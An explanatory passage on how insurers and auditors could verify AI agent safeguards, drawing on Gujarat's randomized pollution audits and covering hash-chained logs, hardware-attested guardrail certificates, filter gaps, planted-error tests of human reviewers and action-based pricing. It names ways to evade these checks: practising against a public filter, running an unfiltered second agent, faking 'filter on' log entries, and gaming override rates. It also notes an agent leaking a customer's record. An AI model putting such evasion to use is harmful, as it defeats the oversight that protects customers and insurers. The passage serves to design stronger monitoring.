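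The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell, by 28 percent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall. They had reason to worry about an honest report, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. An honest audit of a retailer's filter would matter less if the insurer never acted on the result.

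The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat visits. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents officials and auditors from choosing who audits whom.

A later experiment in the Gujarati city of Surat helps separate the effect of monitoring from that of financial incentives. It covered factories that already had devices sending live pollution readings to the regulator. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in pollution permits, and their emissions fell by 20 to 30 percent compared with the rest. Since both groups had monitors, the difference came from the permit market. An AI insurer's monitoring of a filter would probably also be more effective if the readings affected the premium.

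### Who should choose and pay AI certifiers

Most proposals for private AI certification resemble Gujarat's old system. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that AI developers would typically choose and pay the licensed bodies that certify them. A certifier that wants repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, and competition between certifiers would make this worse. Weil, a law professor, doubts that governments could solve the problem by withdrawing licences from lenient certifiers. Governments would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and they would be using private certifiers because they lack that expertise.

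Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since 1894. Fire insurers backed it at first because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks the system still works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt. That reasoning fits the retailer's agent less well. A shopper whose address leaks may shop elsewhere afterwards, but they had no way to compare shops' filters before the leak.

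Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the resulting claims. This argument is weaker for a policy with conditions, because an insurer that can refuse a claim when the filter was off can accept a careless retailer without having to pay for the leak. It can collect the premium and look for lapses only after a leak, as many cyber insurers did with small firms. An insurer would have a much better reason to inspect the filter properly if it then gave up the right to dispute what it had found.

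Insurers could also copy Gujarat's new system. Each deployer would pay a fixed fee into a pool, software would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat one test in five. This would probably cost more than letting deployers hire their own auditors, since the fixed fee in Gujarat's first year was 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what factories paid for their own. At least some tests should be unannounced. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to cut their pollution for the day, and a retailer can switch on a filter much faster than a factory can clean its smoke.

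### Logs that reveal tampering, and proof from hardware

An auditor has to rely on logs between visits, and whoever controls a log can usually edit it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes storing each piece of evidence about an AI system with a timestamp and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

Suppose the retailer's system sends the insurer a hash of the filter's log every hour. The insurer learns nothing about the shoppers from the hashes, but if somebody edits the 5 December entry in February, the log will no longer match the hash the insurer received in December. Hashes take very little computing power and storage, so even a small deployer could use them. But Saparning's scheme is an untested proposal, and hashes can't expose an entry that was false from the start, such as "filter on" written by a program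 every hour while the filter was off.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with a system in which the hardware certifies which program ran. The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Amazon and other cloud companies rent out these environments.

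1. The retailer puts a filter whose code is public inside a second program, the wrapper, which handles every message to and from the agent. The wrapper's code is public too.
2. The protected environment loads the wrapper and filter and computes a hash of their code. Changing a single line of the filter would change the hash.
3. The retailer loads its agent, including its private instructions. The hash doesn't cover these, so they can stay secret.
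4. A shopper sends a message. The wrapper runs the filter and the agent, and returns a reply.
5. The environment issues a signed certificate. It contains the hash of the code and a second hash computed from the shopper's message and the reply. The cloud company protects the signing key, so the retailer can't forge a certificate.
6. Anyone who has the message and the reply can check the certificate. They confirm the signature with the cloud company's published key, compute both hashes themselves and compare them with the certificate.

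Jin and colleagues tested their own system by altering the filter's code 10 times, the certificate 100 times and the reply 100 times. The checks detected every alteration.

The system suits insurance well in one respect, because a shopper who complains about a leak probably still has the conversation. The insurer can then compare it with the certificate even if the retailer and the developer kept no messages.

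Filtering and replies took 25 to 38 percent longer on the protected computer than on an ordinary one, and each certificate added about a tenth of a second. The protected computer cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the cheapest suitable ordinary one, or about $1,700 a year instead of $90. Even if a busy shop needed several protected computers, they would cost little compared with the $40,000 a year that the filter costs the retailer in the earlier example.

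But whoever checks the proof has to trust the cloud company. In the experiment, the wrapper also sent content to an outside service that ran the filtering model, so the checker had to trust that service too. The filter's code must also be public, which rules out most developers' own filters and lets a dishonest operator practise getting past the filter. A retailer could also use a second, unfiltered agent for its emails and produce certificates only for the agent on its website, so the insurer would have to treat any reply without a certificate as unfiltered.

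### A safeguard that is on but does not work

In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. A perfect certificate would prove that this filter had run, but the filter would still have missed almost half of the unsafe messages. The researchers warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

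Some filters are better than others, but none is complete. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used mathematical verification instead of trial attacks to examine filters built on three language models, and proved that every one had gaps through which harmful content could pass. If a condition requires only "a filter", a business that cares only about its cover therefore has a reason to pick the one that blocks the fewest orders.

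The difference between a safeguard being on and it working is greatest for human approval. Suppose the retailer's staff review 10,000 large refunds a year, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer might stop 80 of the wrong ones, while a reviewer who clicks "approve" within two seconds every time stops none. In both cases the log shows that a person decided on every refund, so both reviewers satisfy a policy that requires human approval.

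Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask how often reviewers override the agent. The careful reviewer would have a rate of 0.8 percent and the careless one zero. However, a very reliable agent would also produce a rate near zero, and staff who knew the insurer was watching the figure could reject a few refunds at random to raise it.

Planting mistakes would be more informative, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into a coding task. The retailer or its auditor could add 50 wrong refunds to the queue over several months, blocked so that no money goes out. A reviewer who caught none of them would almost certainly be catching fewer than 6 percent of real errors. The method takes some staff time and needs the retailer's cooperation, but it measures whether the reviewer is reading the refunds.

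### Prices based on what the agent does

An insurer could also set its price from a record of the agent's actions, without asking which safeguards were on. Xu and colleagues score each action on qualities such as how hard it is to reverse and how much it could affect, then combine the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the likely claim. If the retailer dropped human approval and its agent began issuing larger refunds, the premium would rise without a dispute over whether the retailer had broken a condition.

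In a simulated group of customers, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 when everyone who used the same product paid the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000.

These figures come from simulated losses, and the results from real records are weaker. On 5,000 coding tasks, the score ranked risky runs above safe ones about 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The method also counts read-only actions as harmless. In the retailer's case, the agent read another customer's record and then repeated it to a stranger, so the score would catch the failure only if it rated an ordinary-looking reply as risky.

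Xu and colleagues argue that such pricing works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer can't compare the records of agents that do many different tasks. An agent that handles refunds would qualify, but a general office assistant probably wouldn't.

### Privacy, cost and missing evidence

Detailed monitoring would give insurers a lot of information about other people. A refund agent's logs contain shoppers' names, addresses and complaints, which could then leak from the insurer as well as from the business. The data that Trout and colleagues want developers to share could also reveal a business's plans, for example by showing that it had moved its agent from customer support into financial advice. Cyber insurance customers already feared that insurers would use what they learned against them. Sharing only dated settings and hashes would address much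 of this concern, but the insurer would then know very little about human review.

Small firms would find thorough checks hard to afford. Trout and colleagues accept that careful assessment of AI systems currently takes enough manual work to put off many customers, and they hope that automated tests and data from developers will make it cheaper. Cost also limits checks after a claim. If reconstructing what an agent did costs $30,000, an insurer will rarely do it for a $50,000 privacy claim. For a small deployer, a condition about the developer's filter may be the only kind worth enforcing, because somebody can look up in minutes whether the filter was on.

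Some firms will prefer not to have the evidence, since the insurer or a shopper who sues could use it against them. A retailer that has its developer delete all content has a legitimate privacy reason, though it may also want to avoid keeping evidence.

An insurer could make keeping a log a condition of cover, so that it would treat a retailer with no records like one whose filter was off. Deleting the log would then not help the retailer in a dispute with its insurer, though it might still help in one with the shopper. The rule would also penalise a careful retailer whose logging software had failed. Keeping the record with the developer, or sending hourly hashes to the insurer, would reduce that risk. A retailer that expects to leave its filter on should welcome outside record-keeping, because it could then prove that it had complied. An insurer that offered a discount for it might therefore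 learn something from who declined, since a retailer that expects to switch its filter off every December has reason to refuse.
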